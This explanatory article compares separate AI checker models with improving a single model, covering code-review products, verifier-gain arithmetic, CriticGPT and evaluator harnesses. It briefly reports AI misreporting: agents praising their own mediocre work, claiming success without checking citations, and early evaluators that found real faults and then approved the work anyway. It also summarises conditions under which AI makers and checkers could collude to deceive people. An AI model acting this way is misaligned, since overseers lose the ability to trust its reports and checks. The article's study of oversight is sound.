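# Independent AI review of AI-generated work: separate checker models versus improving a single model

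## How one AI's work is checked by another, and how a check is measured

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now produce computer code, mathematical proofs and research reports faster than people can read them. In independent AI review, a second AI system reads some of the first system's work and accepts it, rejects it or lists its faults. The rival approach puts the same effort into improving the first system, so that it makes fewer mistakes or catches more of its own. People still disagree about which approach makes AI-generated work more reliable, and for what kinds of work.

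Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, a product announcement from March 2026, describes a one-line change to a live service at the company that looked routine and would normally have been approved quickly. An automated reviewer, a team of AI agents (models that work through a task in steps, using tools), flagged the change as critical because it would have broken authentication, the step in which a service confirms who is connecting to it. The fault was fixed before the change went in, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it alone. This one example doesn't show how many faults the reviewer misses. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code it merged, so a Claude reviewer there mostly checks code that Claude wrote.

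Here, the maker is the model that produces the work, and the checker is whatever accepts, rejects or criticises it. Papers on the subject also call the maker a generator, solver, prover or policy, and the checker a verifier, evaluator or reviewer.

### Who signs off

In software teams, a developer or an AI agent proposes a change as a pull request, a bundle of edits that usually needs approval before it joins the shared codebase. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes opposite policies on human review. The software firm StrongDM forbids it in its instructions to agents, while guidelines from the security body OWASP and the Debian Linux project require it for every pull request. In the paper's survey of 2,590 developers at one multinational, those who used AI review found it no easier to keep up with the volume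 of changes than those who did not, though the most overloaded developers may also have been the ones who chose to use it.

Most teams seem to use both AI and human review. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, funded by a vendor of AI review. Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote, and 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. When asked how closely they read the code, 58% said they grasp the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-written pull requests on public GitHub get no review, and that AI agents dominate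 the reviews that do happen.

In autumn 2026, vendors began to let AI reviewers approve code changes. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that its AI reviewer's approval can count toward the number a project requires, if an administrator enables this. Anthropic's March reviewer had left approval to people, but by November, Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* let a project write a policy for where Claude may approve changes. Under the loosest setting, a change written by a bot can merge without a person looking at it. The documentation also warns that a rule letting Claude approve does not by itself start a review, so an approval can appear on a change that nothing has examined.

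### Four uses of a check

A checker's verdict has uses besides approval, and the simplest is choosing among drafts. The maker produces several answers, at once or one after another, and the system keeps one that the checker accepts. The checker only sorts the answers, without changing anything.

Sending work back for revision demands more of a checker than choosing among drafts, because the maker needs to know what is wrong and where. UT Austin's course slides *Models should verify each other* teach one format for this. Each finding includes the problem's location, type and severity, and the maker must answer it exactly once, by fixing the fault, disputing it with evidence, investigating it or, for minor points, acknowledging it. If the two sides still disagree about a serious fault after the allotted rounds, a human decides. The checker's mistakes also do more harm during revision, because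 a wrong rejection can lead the maker to break something that worked instead of just wasting one draft.

A developer can also use the checker's verdicts as the reward for training the maker. The checker's errors then shape the maker, which may learn to produce faults that the checker regularly overlooks.

The remaining use of a checker is to help a human decide. Anthropic's reviewer began this way. Once it was running, the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and people still made the decisions. Meta has gone further and uses a checker to decide which changes a person needs to see. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, named RADAR. It sorts each change by who or what wrote it and drops those in excluded areas. A statistical model then estimates the risk that the change will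 cause a production incident, and only changes below a set threshold go on. Next, a language model reads the code and can accept it only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10, every edit is on a list of safe kinds, such as removing dead code, and there is no sign of risk. Automatic validation follows, and riskier changes go to human reviewers. The paper reports that RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them. According to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026), the open-source project PyTorch now lets an AI reviewer built on the same idea approve its maintainers' pull requests.

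### What "separate" can mean

RADAR always uses its language model alongside a risk score and a set of programs. In other arrangements, the checker is much less independent of the maker. The UT Austin slides use one example to illustrate most of the range of independence. A developer tells a coding agent that cache entries are leaking between tenants, meaning that one customer of a shared system may receive another's stored data. The agent edits the key under which the cache files each entry, adds a test, runs the test suite and declares the fix correct.

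That declaration is a self-check, meaning that the model checks its own work, in this case within the same reply. Some models do this unprompted. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The phrases show that some sort of check took place, but not whether it was any good.

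In a slightly more separate check, the developer asks the model in the same conversation whether its fix is right. The model now has a turn devoted to the question, but its earlier diagnosis is still part of the text it works from. Starting a new session removes that diagnosis, because the model receives the code and the change without the conversation that produced them. The developer can also give the checker a different role, such as finding faults instead of finishing the job, or train it under a different incentive, such as a reward for each real fault it finds. Even with these changes, the maker and the checker may still have identical weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds.

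A checker is more separate from the maker when it has different weights, even if both belong to the same model family, as when a larger model checks a smaller one. A family is a set of models from one developer that share an architecture and much of their training. A checker from another family shares less with the maker. Researchers study how much less by measuring error correlation, the degree to which two models fail on the same items more often than expected by chance.

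The checker furthest from the maker is a program rather than a model. In the cache case, one test creates the same user number under two tenants and checks that there are two distinct entries. It fails on the old key, which shows that it detects the fault, and the agent's explanation can't change the result, however confident it is. But an agent that writes its own test can carry a mistaken diagnosis into both the fix and the test. A formal proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from fixed rules. It is sound, meaning that it never accepts work that is wrong by its stated standard, but someone still has to state the right standard.

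These steps need not come in order. For example, a model from another company that receives the maker's full transcript has different weights but not a fresh context. The slides recommend combining several kinds of separation by using another developer's model in a new session, where it can read the code but not edit it.

Studies differ on what counts as a separate AI reviewer, which makes their results hard to compare. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 248,641 AI-written pull requests with at least one AI review. The product that wrote the code also reviewed it in 208,145 of them, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269, with some getting both. They distinguish reviewers only by product, so Google's Jules and Gemini Code Assist count as two, and products from different companies may run on the same underlying model. Lu and colleagues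 divide by model family, but they treat the base version of a model, trained only to predict text, and the version trained further to follow instructions or reason as two families. They therefore count a Llama model checking its own base version's work as cross-family. The 47% in Kerner's survey is for "agents review the code those agents wrote", which could describe anything from a second question in the same conversation to a fresh session with a new role.

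Engineers distinguished several kinds of independence long before language models existed. *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter from a 1993 National Academies report on the Space Shuttle's software, describes technical independence (the reviewers took no part in development and form their own view of the problem), managerial independence (an outside organisation decides what to examine and how) and financial independence (someone outside the project controls the review budget). NASA's software handbook lists much the same kinds. Swapping one model for another provides only technical independence. The chapter also reports a drawback of independence, which the US Air Force observed: the further reviewers were from the daily work, the later their findings arrived.

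### Measuring a checker

Any checker, whether or not it is separate from the model that did the work, can err in two ways. False acceptance means passing wrong work, and its rate is the share of wrong work that the checker passes. False rejection means failing correct work, and its rate is the share of correct work that the checker fails. Either rate is easy to reduce to zero if the other is allowed to rise. For example, a checker that passes everything never rejects correct work, but it is useless because it also accepts all wrong work.

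The figures that companies publish often don't measure how many faults a checker misses. Engineers at Anthropic marked fewer than 1% of the automated reviewer's findings as incorrect, which suggests that its complaints are usually right but doesn't show how much it overlooks. Anthropic later examined past incidents on its claude.ai site and found that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. Those bugs had already reached production, so they were probably harder to spot than most. Adams and colleagues report that engineers at Meta later reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and that the RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. But RADAR selects low-risk changes by design, and many of them would have been harmless without any checker.

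To find out what a checker adds, one needs work whose correctness is already known. Precision is the share of accepted work that is correct. Lu and colleagues, in the study of 37 models that introduced the measure, subtract from it the accuracy of the maker alone:

verifier gain = precision − maker accuracy

Suppose a maker answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Its checker accepts 90% of the right answers (54) and 30% of the wrong ones (12). Of the 66 accepted answers, 54 are right, so precision is 82%, a gain of 22 percentage points over the maker's 60%. If false acceptance rises to 70% and nothing else changes, the checker accepts 28 wrong answers, precision falls to 54 out of 82, or 66%, and the gain shrinks to 6 points.

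In general, for a maker with accuracy *a* and a checker with false rejection rate *r* and false acceptance rate *f*:

precision = *a*(1 − *r*) / [*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*f*]

The gain is positive whenever 1 − *r* is greater than *f*, meaning the checker is more likely to pass a right answer than a wrong one. Its size also depends on the maker, so a gain measured on one maker does not carry over to another. With a maker that is right 95% of the time, the better of the two checkers raises precision to 98%, a gain of only about 3 points, because the maker makes few errors.

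That number describes only the accepted answers. It leaves out the 34 that the better checker rejected, 6 of which were right. If nothing replaces those, the system delivers 54 right answers, while the maker alone would have delivered 60. Lu and colleagues have the maker try again until the checker accepts an answer, and they treat the gain as the limit that this process approaches with unlimited attempts. They assume that the maker has some chance of solving each problem. Where it has none, trying again lowers accuracy. If the maker gets the same 40 questions wrong every time, and each new wrong answer has a 30% chance of being accepted, the checker eventually accepts a wrong answer to all 40 and accuracy falls back to 60%. The measure held up reasonably well on their benchmarks. Across 144 pairings of maker and checker, predicted gains tracked the real ones, and more closely with ten attempts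 allowed than with three.

A maker that is right 82% of the time without a checker is as accurate as the first system. It also answers every question in one attempt, while the checked system needs about one and a half attempts, and as many checks, for each answer it accepts. To match the system with the weaker checker, the maker only needs to improve from 60% to 66%. A checker that produces a substantial gain can still be a worse investment than improving the maker, if the same money and computation would have raised the maker's accuracy more.

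## The case for a separate checker

People who favour a separate checker argue that even a much better maker could still be a poor judge of its own work. They often argue from human institutions. Companies have someone else audit an accountant's books rather than try to hire accountants who never make mistakes. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran et al., 2026) describes a data-analysis system at the company Isotopes AI that follows the same rule. Its coding agents cannot declare their code finished, even if it passes its tests, and a critic can veto it. The paper argues that with a single agent, the system that "craves completion" also decides whether the work is complete.

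### Dividing the roles

Eric Drexler, a researcher at the University of Oxford, makes a general version of the argument in *The Open Agency Model* (2023). He compares two ways of using advanced AI for a large job, such as building a factory or developing a drug. In the first, a single agent plans the work, carries it out and reports on it, and its plans might stay inside the model where nobody can read them. In the second, some models propose plans, others criticise them to help people choose, and specialised agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps while monitors track progress. Each plan then has to be clear enough for another system to act on, and critics can reject one that is badly explained. Drexler thinks merging planning, execution and auditing into one opaque process would have serious drawbacks and would only appear simpler. He makes an exception for narrow tasks such as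 driving, which one agent can handle efficiently.

In *Role architectures applying LLMs to consequential tasks*, Drexler argues that dividing a job into roles can make sense even if one model can do all of it. The same model can fill every role, and a new role may need only a new prompt. Adding a human reviewer means paying another salary, whereas adding a check by a model takes only computing time. Drexler also answers an objection based on machine learning's "bitter lesson", that simple systems have tended to beat complex ones. He says the lesson applies to how people build models, not to how they organise work, since even a universal model would need different prompts for different tasks.

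The maker and checker can be the same model, but this gives up some protection. Drexler's essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) lists conditions that would make it easier for AI systems to collude in deceiving people, including a small number of systems, similar histories and goals, free communication and repeated rounds. A maker and a checker that run on the same model and exchange comments until they agree meet all four. Drexler recommends using diverse critics with different information and opposing goals, any one of which might expose a deception.

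### What a second agent adds

Supporters say that a separate checker has one job and no stake in the work. A language model's stake comes mostly from what is in its conversation, and a checker with a fresh context starts without the maker's reasons or the instruction the maker was given to finish the task.

*Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), a guide to the Anthropic product feature of that name, explains why giving the writing agent the grading criteria isn't enough. The agent would report success whenever it believed it had succeeded, and it wouldn't reopen a web page it had cited to check that the quotation was exact. The feature's grader runs on the same model with the same tools, but it sees only the work and the criteria. The loop cannot continue until the grader gives a verdict on every criterion.

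People can inspect those verdicts, as the guide's example shows. A writer agent drafts a one-page brief on the economics of fast chargers for electric cars, and the grader fetches each cited page, looks for the quoted words and checks that the brief covers seven required topics. The grader rejected the first draft because it gave no figure for demand charges, a major running cost, and took an operator's losses from a news article instead of an official filing. The second draft cited a document on the US securities regulator's website, but the grader identified it as a press release and rejected the brief again. The third draft passed. Comparing the verdicts with the criteria also shows that the grader made a mistake. The criteria required the operator's most recent annual or quarterly filing, but in a run from May 2026 the grader accepted a loss for 2024, even though listed companies file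 every quarter and a more recent filing should have been available.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that this kind of grading raised task success by up to 10 percentage points over a standard prompting loop in the company's own tests, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. The announcement doesn't say whether the standard loop also had the written criteria. If it didn't, the criteria could account for part of the gain.

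A separate checker may also be easier to make strict. A maker told to doubt every decision may never commit to a design, whereas a separate checker can be suspicious without making the maker hesitant. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk about Anthropic's experiments, point out that people can recognise a bad meal without being able to cook a better one. Nowicki and Bhat advise erring towards strictness, because an overly strict grader adds an extra round while a lenient one lets the bad version through. This advice overlooks the harm that wrong rejections can do during revision, though their guide does recommend telling the grader what to ignore so that it doesn't keep rejecting work over style.

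Vijayaraghavan and colleagues run their writers and critics on models from different companies, hoping that the critics will have different blind spots. They cite the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which every layer of defence has holes and harm gets through only where the holes line up. They report that the system intercepts over 90% of errors before users see them, though this rate can include only the errors that somebody eventually found. In their worked example, the critic correctly sent back code that had failed to extract invoice numbers, dates and totals from PDF files, but a few lines of ordinary code could also have detected the blank fields.

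In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) tries to give agents from the same model family different blind spots by controlling what each one can see. A Composer drafts a document, a Corroborator checks its claims against the sources, and a Critic judges the argument without access to the sources. The software blocks that access, so the restriction doesn't depend on the Critic following instructions. In one task, the Composer had to summarise the themes of a body of research but received only a search transcript with titles, authors and snippets. It invented the themes in its first draft, which the Corroborator rejected. A later draft that simply listed the papers passed the Corroborator, but the Critic scored it 28 out of 100. On the fourth attempt, the Composer declined to invent a synthesis and offered four alternatives, which the Critic scored at 85, just enough to pass.

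Waites ran 474 projects for a total of $149, but without a comparison group. The Corroborator marked 52% of 733 documents as containing unsupported claims. The paper presents this near-even split as a sign of genuine quality control, but marking documents at random would produce a similar split. Scores rose by about 25 points on average between first and final drafts, but the Critic awarded those scores, and no expert panel graded the documents. The system also drafted the paper, under Waites's direction.

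### A planner, a maker and an evaluator

The most detailed practical account is *Harness design for long-running application development*, a March 2026 post by Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic. A harness is the software around a model that gives it instructions and tools and decides what happens next. Rajasekaran had found that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre, especially in matters of taste such as visual design. He assigned making and judging to separate agents, inspired by generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network is trained to produce data and another to distinguish it from real data.

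Rajasekaran started with web pages. The evaluator opened each page in a browser and scored its design quality, originality, craft and functionality, then the maker revised it. This went on for 5 to 15 rounds. Rajasekaran gave the evaluator examples with detailed scores so that its scores would better match his own judgment. For a fictional Dutch art museum, the maker had produced a polished dark landing page by the ninth round. In the tenth, it discarded the page and built a 3D gallery with doorways between rooms and paintings on the walls.

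More rounds didn't always help, and Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. Even the first drafts, made before any feedback, were noticeably better than pages made with no prompting. Both agents had the criteria in their prompts, so some of the improvement came from telling the maker what good design meant.

To build whole applications, Rajasekaran added a planner, which expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. The planner leaves out most technical detail, because a mistake there would carry into everything built on it. The maker then builds one feature at a time, in stages called sprints.

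Before each sprint, the two agents agree on a contract that defines what counts as finished. The maker proposes what it will build and how to verify it, the evaluator reviews the proposal, and they exchange files until they agree. The maker writes no code until then. Because the maker helps set its own test, the evaluator lacks what NASA calls managerial independence.

At the end of the sprint, the evaluator uses Playwright, a browser-automation tool, to click through the running program as a user would. It also tests the database and the interfaces through which the program's parts exchange data. It then grades the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. The sprint fails if any score falls below the minimum for that criterion, so excellent design can't make up for a feature that doesn't work. When a sprint fails, the maker receives a detailed account of what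 went wrong.

### The broken game and the playable one

Rajasekaran compared this harness with a single agent, using Claude Opus 4.5 for both. He asked each to build a program that lets people design and play retro video games. According to the post, the single agent's run took 20 minutes and cost $9. Its program looked plausible until he tried to play a game. The characters appeared on screen, but nothing responded to his input because the connection between the characters and the code that runs the game was broken.

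The harness took six hours and cost $200, over 20 times as much. He could play the game it produced, but it also had faults. His character overlapped with a platform after landing on it, and he got stuck behind a wall too high to jump.

The evaluator's reports were precise enough for the maker to act on. The contract for the level editor alone had 27 criteria. One required a tool to fill a rectangle with tiles, and the evaluator found that it placed tiles only where the drag started and ended. Another required users to be able to delete a character's starting point, but the delete key worked only when two values were set, and clicking on the character set only one. The evaluator also found a server fault that, according to Prabaker and Wilson, had passed unit tests, which test small pieces of code in isolation.

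Getting the evaluator to this standard took several rounds of work. Rajasekaran writes that "out of the box, Claude is a poor QA agent", meaning a poor tester. Early versions identified real faults, then argued that they weren't a big deal and approved the work anyway. They also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. He read the evaluator's logs, looked for places where its judgement differed from his, and rewrote its instructions. Separation alone didn't make the evaluator strict, but it let him correct the evaluator without also changing the maker. He found this far easier than making the maker critical of its own work. Even after the tuning, some layouts were slightly off, and bugs remained in deeply nested features that the evaluator hadn't tested thoroughly.

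An engineer at Anthropic gives a related warning from a different project with teams of Claude agents. The agents work towards whatever the verifier accepts, so the verifier has to be nearly perfect or Claude "will solve the wrong problem".

The comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator. Rajasekaran describes one run of each system on this request. The harness also had a planner, which expanded his one-sentence request into 16 features over ten sprints. A single agent with the same plan and a $200 budget might have found the broken controls itself. Prabaker and Wilson present the harness as an expensive experiment, not an efficient way to build an application.

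The maker and evaluator were also both Claude, so the experiment separated their roles and contexts but not their model families. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, which documents the grader that Nowicki and Bhat describe, calls the agent "self-evaluating" even though the grader has its own context. Someone who prefers a single model could reasonably count Rajasekaran's result as a success for that approach, since it used only one model with two sets of instructions.

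### When the evaluator stopped being necessary

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 while Rajasekaran was simplifying the harness, removing one component at a time to see which still mattered. The new model could build for over two hours without sprints, so he dropped them and moved the evaluator's check to the end of the build. The evaluator still helped with the parts of a build at the edge of the model's ability, but it became "unnecessary overhead" on tasks the model could do reliably. This fits the arithmetic of verifier gain, which is small when the maker rarely errs.

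Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when the current model can't do a task reliably alone. He argues that every part of a harness rests on an assumption about what the model can't do, and that these assumptions can quickly go out of date. A better model did make some of the hand-designed division of labour redundant, which is awkward for Drexler's answer to the bitter lesson. Rajasekaran expects useful combinations of agents to move to harder tasks rather than disappear.

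One such task was to build a music-production program that runs in a browser. After the first build with Opus 4.6, the evaluator reported that several core features were display-only. For example, users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the instruments had no control panels. In the second round, it found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound.

The whole run cost $124.70, of which the three rounds of evaluation accounted for only $10.39, according to the post's breakdown. The two rounds of building that followed the evaluator's feedback cost $42.77. Most of the expense of having an evaluator therefore came from fixing the problems it found, and those fixes also produced the improvement.

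The evaluator couldn't judge the music itself because Claude couldn't hear it. It could set the tempo, add a melody and check that the controls worked, but listeners thought the music was poor, according to Prabaker and Wilson.

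## Models trained to find faults in other models' work

Rajasekaran made his evaluator stricter by rewriting its instructions. A developer can also train a model to criticise, rewarding it for finding real faults and penalising it for inventing them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI did this. Its critic, CriticGPT, belonged to the GPT-4 family and reviewed short pieces of Python code, most of which ChatGPT had written.

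### How to train a critic

Training a critic model starts with collecting work that has known faults. McAleese and colleagues paid programmers to plant subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. The programmers also had to run an existing critic on the altered code and check that it missed the bug at least once in three attempts. This made the planted bugs noticeably harder to find.

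The critic then writes several critiques of the same code, each made up of quoted lines with comments. The programmer who planted the bug scores every critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught that bug, whether it missed anything else serious and whether it invented a problem, and also scores its overall quality.

A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the overall scores. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the critic over many rounds so that it writes critiques the reward model scores highly. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way, except that people rated answers instead of critiques.

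Planted bugs help because they give raters something definite to look for. Raters comparing critiques of ordinary faulty code often disagreed about which was better, and agreed more when they had a description of a specific bug. Critics trained only on unaltered code did far worse in OpenAI's automated tests, even at finding natural bugs. But planting bugs also taught the critic to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted ones.

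### From summaries to code

Two years earlier, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI used a simpler method in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained a model to imitate critiques written by people, without rewarding it for finding faults. The model critiqued short summaries that answered questions about a passage, such as where a story is set. It had written many of the summaries itself, so much of this was self-checking, but the critiques were meant for human evaluators. The research is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways weaker supervisors can judge the work of stronger AI systems.

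In the main experiment, people listed the flaws in a summary, either alone or with up to eight of the model's critiques on screen. Those who saw critiques listed about 50% more flaws. They might have been accepting bad critiques, so the researchers also had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Reviewers found that flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers of those summaries judged 71% of the reviewers' criticisms valid when reviewers had help and 73% when they didn't, so the extra criticisms were about as good as the rest.

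Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their summaries were also harder to criticise. People found no flaw in fewer than 15% of the weakest model's summaries and in more than 30% of the strongest model's. Even when people found a flaw, critics had more trouble with the larger models' summaries. Larger models still wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, so skill at criticising grew faster than the difficulty of criticising them. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think this was a fundamental trend, and the results on artificial tasks such as addition were less consistent.

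The study also gives some support for improving the model that does the work rather than adding a separate checker. The model could use its critiques to revise its summaries, but having it rewrite a summary several times without a critique and keep the version it rated best appeared to work at least as well. The model still had to rate its own drafts, so this result is stronger evidence against written critiques than against checking.

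CriticGPT was tested against people as well. *(The reviewers came from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers.)*

The hired reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and took about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than they did. Raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to the human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, and 63% of the time on natural bugs that a person had already noticed. McAleese and colleagues think some people could do better than the model. The hired reviewers made fewer comments than it did, and some didn't know the software libraries involved.

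Ordinary ChatGPT also caught more planted bugs than the programmers, so special training explains only part of CriticGPT's lead over them. The researchers estimate that a model without that training would need about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to catch as many planted bugs. This estimate is a rough extrapolation and concerns the kind of bug CriticGPT had practised on.

The critiques made no significant difference on a harder task, in which programmers had 20 minutes to tell a correct solution to a programming-competition problem from an incorrect one without running either. OpenAI had sampled many attempts to obtain those solutions but gave the critic only one attempt at each review. The researchers suspect that this imbalance is why the critiques didn't help.

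### Real faults and invented ones

One program in the CriticGPT paper was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". It checked whether a file's full path began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly detected that files in a folder such as "/safedir2" would also pass. But it also flagged the harmless choice to open files only for reading as something that could create vulnerabilities.

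Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch the bug, and also more likely to include something false or trivial. OpenAI could adjust the balance without retraining the critic. For each piece of code, a search produced 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest total:

reward model's score + (length bonus × number of passages criticised)

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which find more real faults but also report more that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT.

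Adding a person improved the balance between completeness and false or trivial complaints. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted some of its comments. Their reviews were about as complete as CriticGPT's own and more complete than those of people working alone. They contained fewer invented bugs and quibbles than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than those of people working alone.

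In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that a person had rated flawless, most of them not about code. When it reported a problem, a second person read the critique and reviewed the answer. In 24% of these cases, the second person found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without a critique, second raters lowered the rating that much for only 6% of answers first rated flawless. CriticGPT therefore exposed faults that people had overlooked, but about three quarters of its warnings did not lead to a substantially lower rating.

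False alarms are most harmful when faults are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 code changes contain a serious fault. A critic catches 18 of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the 980 sound changes, which is 98 false alarms. Of its 116 warnings, 18 are right, or 16%. If each warning takes 15 minutes to check, developers spend 29 hours on them and may well start ignoring the critic. A more cautious critic catches only 14 of the faults but flags 1% of the sound changes. It gives about 24 warnings, of which 14 are right, and checking them takes six hours.

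### AI reviewers in daily use

CriticGPT's results are now mainly of historical interest. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe OpenAI's successor to CriticGPT and say that the earlier research wasn't suitable for deployment. CriticGPT saw one short block of code, whereas the new reviewer can search a project's whole repository and run code. OpenAI trained its coding models GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to review code as well as write it, so the same underlying model is both maker and checker. The post doesn't explain the training method.

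Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer's comments to maximise this quantity:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

In the example above, suppose a false alarm wastes only the 15 minutes needed to check it. A real catch would have to save more than about an hour and a half to justify the first critic's warnings, but only about 26 minutes to justify the second's. OpenAI chose to miss somewhat more faults in return for fewer false alarms. It makes the opposite choice for the automated checks it uses to train the maker, because catching as many mistakes as possible matters more there. GPT-5 caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the repository and could run code, and special training improved the results further.

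Anthropic and GitHub reduce false alarms by checking the warnings as well as the code. According to *Code Review*, Anthropic's documentation for its reviewer, several agents each look for a different class of bug, and then a verification step compares their findings with how the code behaves. Customers can cap the number of minor comments or require claims about the code's behaviour to cite a file and line. Anthropic also uses developers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to tune the reviewer.

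Pogorelec (2026) reports in *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* that Copilot now gives the same change to several reviewers. The cheapest tier, Lite, has four reviewers and publishes a comment only if enough of them report the same issue, so a real bug that only one reviewer noticed can go unreported. The Balanced and Max tiers use another reviewer to check the findings. In one case, a reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing, but another file already handled missing products, so Copilot had a reason to drop the warning.

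Much of the data these companies publish is about usage. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot does more than one in five code reviews on GitHub and comments in 71% of its reviews. Anthropic reports that its reviewer flagged problems in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines and 31% of those under 50 lines. OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day by October 2025. None of these figures measures whether the comments were correct.

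Figures on how developers respond are more informative. At OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate was 46% on pull requests written entirely by Codex, the company's coding agent, and 53% on those written by people. But a developer can ignore a correct comment, or make a needless change to satisfy a wrong one. GitHub tracks whether developers fix flagged problems before merging, and Anthropic shows customers how many comments developers have resolved, but neither company's account gives an overall rate.

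In October, *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) introduced GitHub's benchmark for measuring fault detection, which contains 219 proposed changes from open-source projects. With a budget of $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of the critical bugs, while the best single-model setup caught 61.3%, according to Pogorelec. In GitHub's wider tests, Lite caught an estimated 57% of issues, Balanced 61% and Max 67%. GitHub tested Max on a different set of changes, so its figure may not be directly comparable.

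Balanced had the highest share of comments that pointed to real issues, at 75%, which leaves 25% that did not. By contrast, Anthropic's engineers marked less than 1% of findings incorrect. The products differ, but some of the gap may come from engineers who ignore a wrong comment without marking it.

OpenAI also tested its reviewer on known bugs, and it caught more of them in human-written code than in Codex's. The bugs came from an earlier AI reviewer's comments that people had confirmed, so the test leaves out any that the earlier reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. Anthropic's Claude Code team combines AI review with automated checks and risk-based human approval, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026).

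### Testing critics on errors that experts have marked

A critic can reject faulty work for the wrong reason. A test that scores only verdicts would mark the critic correct, even though its comments would lead the maker to fix the wrong thing. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents a group of datasets that can expose this problem. They cover medicine, mathematics, science, coding, law and Lojban, an invented language. Each contains long solutions with expert annotations that confirm the reasoning or identify its errors. A model first judges whether a solution is flawed, and its explanation is then compared with the expert's.

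A model that can tell when a solution is flawed can't always identify the error. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at identifying the error. On medical questions, the best model identified the error in 80% of flawed solutions, compared with 34% for a single clinician. The hardest test used arguments about code that reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning. The best model found the flaw in 40% of them and the human experts in 26%, though the experts often disagreed with one another.

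For the science questions, Recchia and colleagues also gave OpenAI's o3 model the correct solution alongside the flawed one. It then agreed with the experts about the first error 79% of the time, compared with 69% for the best model without that help. A model given the correct solution could therefore identify some errors that the best unaided model missed. All the models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. A Claude model decided whether each explanation matched the expert's, which could have favoured certain styles of explanation.

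FindTheFlaws is better suited to testing whether a critic understands an error than to predicting how many false alarms it will raise in actual use, because half of the science solutions and almost three quarters of the medical ones are flawed. If half of the 1,000 code changes in the earlier example had been faulty, the first critic would have given 450 correct warnings and 50 false ones. Then 90% of its warnings would have been right instead of 16%, though its ability would not have changed.

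## The case for one model that checks itself

A better maker leaves fewer faults for a critic to find, and it also makes the critic's warnings less useful. Suppose the maker in the earlier example improves until only 5 of its 1,000 code changes are faulty instead of 20. The cautious critic still catches 70% of the faults and flags 1% of the sound changes. It now gives about 13 warnings, and 3 or 4 of them are right. Before the improvement, 14 of its 24 warnings were right.

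The maker may also be better able to repair its work. It has the reasoning behind each step, including approaches it tried and dropped, while an outside checker has to reconstruct this from the finished product. If the maker finds a doubtful step halfway through, it can change course before building on it. A checker that comes in at the end may force a lot of rebuilding, which in Rajasekaran's music program cost four times as much as the evaluation.

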